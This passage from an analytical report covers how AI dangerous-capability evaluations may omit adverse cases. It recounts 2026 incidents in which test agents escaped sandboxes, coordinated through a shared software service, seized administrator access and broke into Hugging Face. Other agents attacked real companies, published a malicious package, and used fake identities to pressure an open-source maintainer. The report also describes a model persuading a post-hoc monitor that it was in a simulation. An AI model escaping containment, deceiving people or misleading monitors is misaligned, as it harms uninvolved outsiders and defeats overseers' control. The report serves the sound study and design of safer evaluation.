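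On present evidence, published evaluations often omit information that readers need to judge the adverse case, and a few have omitted the case itself. This does not establish a systematic bias across developers. The best evidence for such a bias is METR's review, which concerns a single argument.

### Repeating a random sample of past evaluations

An independent team could check whether published evaluations leave out adverse cases by repeating old evaluations under settings it had fixed in advance. It would need to choose the evaluations at random from developers' internal records, because a sample of published ones would miss any that developers had kept private. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office could ask developers for a list of the evaluations in those records. Developers would have to keep the old models available, including versions that rarely refuse requests.

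For each evaluation, the team would first write down several reasonable test settings that used only tools available at the time and cost about as much as the original. It would then pick one at random and run it alongside the developer's own settings. Today's best scaffold would raise almost any old result, so a higher score with it wouldn't show that the original evaluation had left out an adverse case. The team would also need to repeat each test often enough that luck didn't determine which settings scored higher.

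With 40 evaluations and no bias, the developer's settings should give the lower score in about 20. A count of 32 would be very hard to explain by chance, because unbiased choices would produce 32 or more in only about one in 11,000 such samples. If the bias were weaker, and the developer's settings had a 70% chance of scoring lower, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about four times in five. These figures treat the evaluations as independent, so the sample shouldn't include many tests from the same team.

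The team should also count how often the new settings would have changed the decision. Settings that consistently scored models two points too low would hardly matter if every model was far below the danger threshold, but a bias in developers' choices that affected only the few models near the threshold would be much more serious.

Threat scenarios need a separate check, because rerunning a test can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for. Outside experts could write the scenarios they would have tested, using only the information available before each release. If several experts independently named the same serious case and there was no sign of it in the developer's records, that would count as an omission. If the records showed that staff had considered and rejected the case, their written reasons would help show whether they did so because of cost, time, secrecy or commercial interest.

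## When testing the adverse case is itself dangerous

Developers may also leave out a case because the test could hurt someone. A realistic test of a model's hacking ability gives the model what a hacker has, including live internet access, no refusals or filters, and hours or days to keep trying. These conditions also make it easier for the model to harm people outside the test. In summer 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had acted against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, Anthropic had wrongly believed the connection was closed, and OpenAI's agents had broken through the barrier meant to keep them offline.

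### AISI's open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

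Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave again, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI hadn't planned for an agent that would use its internet access against people. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The prompts didn't forbid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear to AISI that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

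A case of this kind was foreseeable, even if the details were new. In March, AISI had published a test of whether agents could break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. On 21 July, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the same day. Four days later, AISI's agents began acting against outsiders. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and concedes that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough.

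### Anthropic's misconfigured exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

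In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security firm's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation and stopped after identifying the target as real.

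Those six runs are about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. A failure that rare would probably not appear in a trial of a few hundred runs, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands should expect it. The count was also incomplete, because the first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in September. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

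Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its boundaries. That combination may have been hard to imagine, but the open connection was an ordinary error that a check before each evaluation could have caught. Someone could also have checked whether a real company had the fictional company's name. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic for taking about three months to notice an incident from April, and for starting to look only after OpenAI's disclosure. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

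Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The configuration error that let Mythos 5 reach outsiders therefore doesn't fully explain why the model carried on.

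### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability without the filters it uses in public products, in sandboxes meant to control all outside access. In July, agents escaped and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so no decision about its release would have prevented the harm.

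OpenAI had given each run its own environment, but it hadn't planned for agents in separate runs to cooperate through an internal service they all used to get software. OpenAI's technical report on the breach shows this was the most foreseeable of the three cases. Agents began leaving one another messages on the service in May, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents in a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

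On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. It took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began escaping through another flaw, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity behind that breach until 19 July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. But the danger was already clear when it restarted the tests on 7 July, because two days earlier it had found that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, another research group, investigated the breach independently, but Fortune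 (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the earlier weeks therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

### New rules for testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August. That day, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out new rules for anyone testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Cyber tests now run without internet access by default, and evaluators must check the isolation before each evaluation. They should also confirm that every task has a solution and, under close supervision, have the model try to escape. Prompts must state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants these limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access can turn out to be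 false.

A live monitor must also follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of bounds. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. It flagged about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed. Evaluators should therefore have a monitor check the actions both with and without the model's reasoning.

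AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It is also searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work still to do. By December, it had tested models on Zero Energy with the internet off.

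OpenAI's plan includes tighter network controls, more confined test environments, regular security testing and monitoring of its models' reasoning. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will also review how outsiders test its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run. It mentions another incident, on 29 July, when Irregular was testing an OpenAI model. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach eight days earlier, so a public warning had not been enough to make every test safe.

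### What the safer tests may miss

A sealed test can't fully measure how well a model finds new tools online, exploits public services or deceives real people. These abilities matter to an attacker, and AISI's agents used some of them without any prompting.

Live monitoring can also change the score. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, the monitor stops 20 of them, and 30 of the remaining 80 succeed. The success rate is 30% if the stopped runs count as failures and 37.5% if they are excluded. If all the stopped runs would have succeeded, the rate without monitoring would have been 50%. With a danger threshold of 40%, the decision could depend on how the stopped runs would have ended, so reports should give the number of stopped runs separately.

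Explicit limits create a similar problem, because a model that obeys them may fail a task that it would complete for a criminal who set none. When evaluators remove impossible tasks, they also remove a condition that helped to produce the summer's incidents, so Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Inside a secure environment, evaluators can use an impossible task to find out whether a model will give up or break the rules.

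### What simulations and proxy tasks can recover

Evaluators can learn much of what they need to know about a model's technical skill from simulated networks. A model can spend many hours breaking into one without touching a real company. Evaluators can make the simulation more realistic by storing copies of software and websites inside it, but they have to secure that store as carefully as the rest of the test. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that was there to supply them with software without connecting them directly to the internet.

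Simulations can also show whether a model would attack outsiders. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The simulations revealed this without putting anyone outside at risk.

Anthropic built a simulated exercise that included features of its own incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model correctly regarded at least part of the situation as fake, so the rates can't show how often the same models would harm someone they knew to be real. The rates may also be too high because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, or too low if a model recognises a test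 and behaves better to pass it.

Proxy tasks can test a model's willingness to attack separately from its skill. When Anthropic recreated part of the Hugging Face attack in a simulation, it made the security flaws easy to exploit so that the result depended mainly on whether a model chose to attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models attacked, but a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating did so in 38% of runs. A separate test in a sealed range could then measure whether a model had the skill to defeat harder defences.

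If a model attempts an attack in 30% of runs and has the skill to succeed in 40%, multiplying the two results gives a success rate of 12%. This is correct only if skill and willingness are independent. They may not be, because a model that can find a way to break in may be more likely to try.

Some of the missing evidence can come only from use. In its documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use, and that long runs on a network were hard to test thoroughly in a short time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* uses this to argue for relying more on staged release and live monitoring. That would give evaluators realistic evidence but put real systems at some risk, so the earliest stages should involve few users and limited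 permissions.

### Two readings of the incidents

One argument for limiting adverse tests is that the people and companies affected never agreed to take part. In several of AISI's cases, only human vigilance prevented harm, and a more capable agent might have got past it. Ordinary use might also have been safer than the tests because public products have safeguards. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its public models, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

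The opposite reading is that these cases badly needed testing. Anthropic's normal pre-release checks gave no warning of how severe the problem was. Its investigation also pointed to a decision, made while training Mythos 5, to leave out some exercises designed to teach the model to accept that a task was impossible. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. It now considers this a mistake, though in its evaluations at the time the change looked like a small decline.

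Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to show off the models' power. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the embarrassing details the organisations published, such as OpenAI's decision to let a suspicious run continue.

The incidents support stronger containment more than milder tests. Anthropic and OpenAI never meant their agents to reach outside systems in these exercises, and AISI could have given its agents the tools they needed without an open connection. But OpenAI's experience also shows that a sealed environment may fail when the model inside is good at finding flaws. Evaluators should therefore also plan for an adverse case in the test itself, in which the model is more capable than they expect and one layer of protection has already failed. If they can't contain that case, they should postpone the test and treat the ability as unmeasured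 rather than absent.

### Measuring the loss of realism

Evaluators could find out how much realism they lose by running the same model on the same tasks, with the same token budget, scaffold and scoring rule, in three environments. The first would be fully sealed, the second would add stored copies of websites and software, and the third would have a monitored connection to approved sites and to targets whose owners had agreed to take part. About 170 runs in each environment would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 55% between any two, by the usual formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level. At the $10 that AISI paid for an average long run, all 510 runs would cost about $5,100, not counting staff and security.

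If the scores differed by only a few points, sealed tests would be good enough for that type of task. If the gap were larger but the stored copies closed most of it, evaluators could use the copies and keep the internet connection off. If a large gap remained, they would have reason to add it to the safety margin or keep a few supervised live tests. They would have to repeat the comparison for new models, which may make better use of the internet.

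Willingness to cause harm is harder to check, because nobody should provoke a model into attacking people who haven't agreed to it. Developers could instead record how often live monitors block such attempts in ordinary use, then see whether the models that behaved worst in simulations are also blocked most often, after adjusting for differences in the tasks they are given. Researchers could also make a simulation gradually harder for models to distinguish from real use. If harmful actions became rarer as a result, simulated rates would probably overstate the danger to real people. If the rates barely changed, evaluators would have more reason to trust them.
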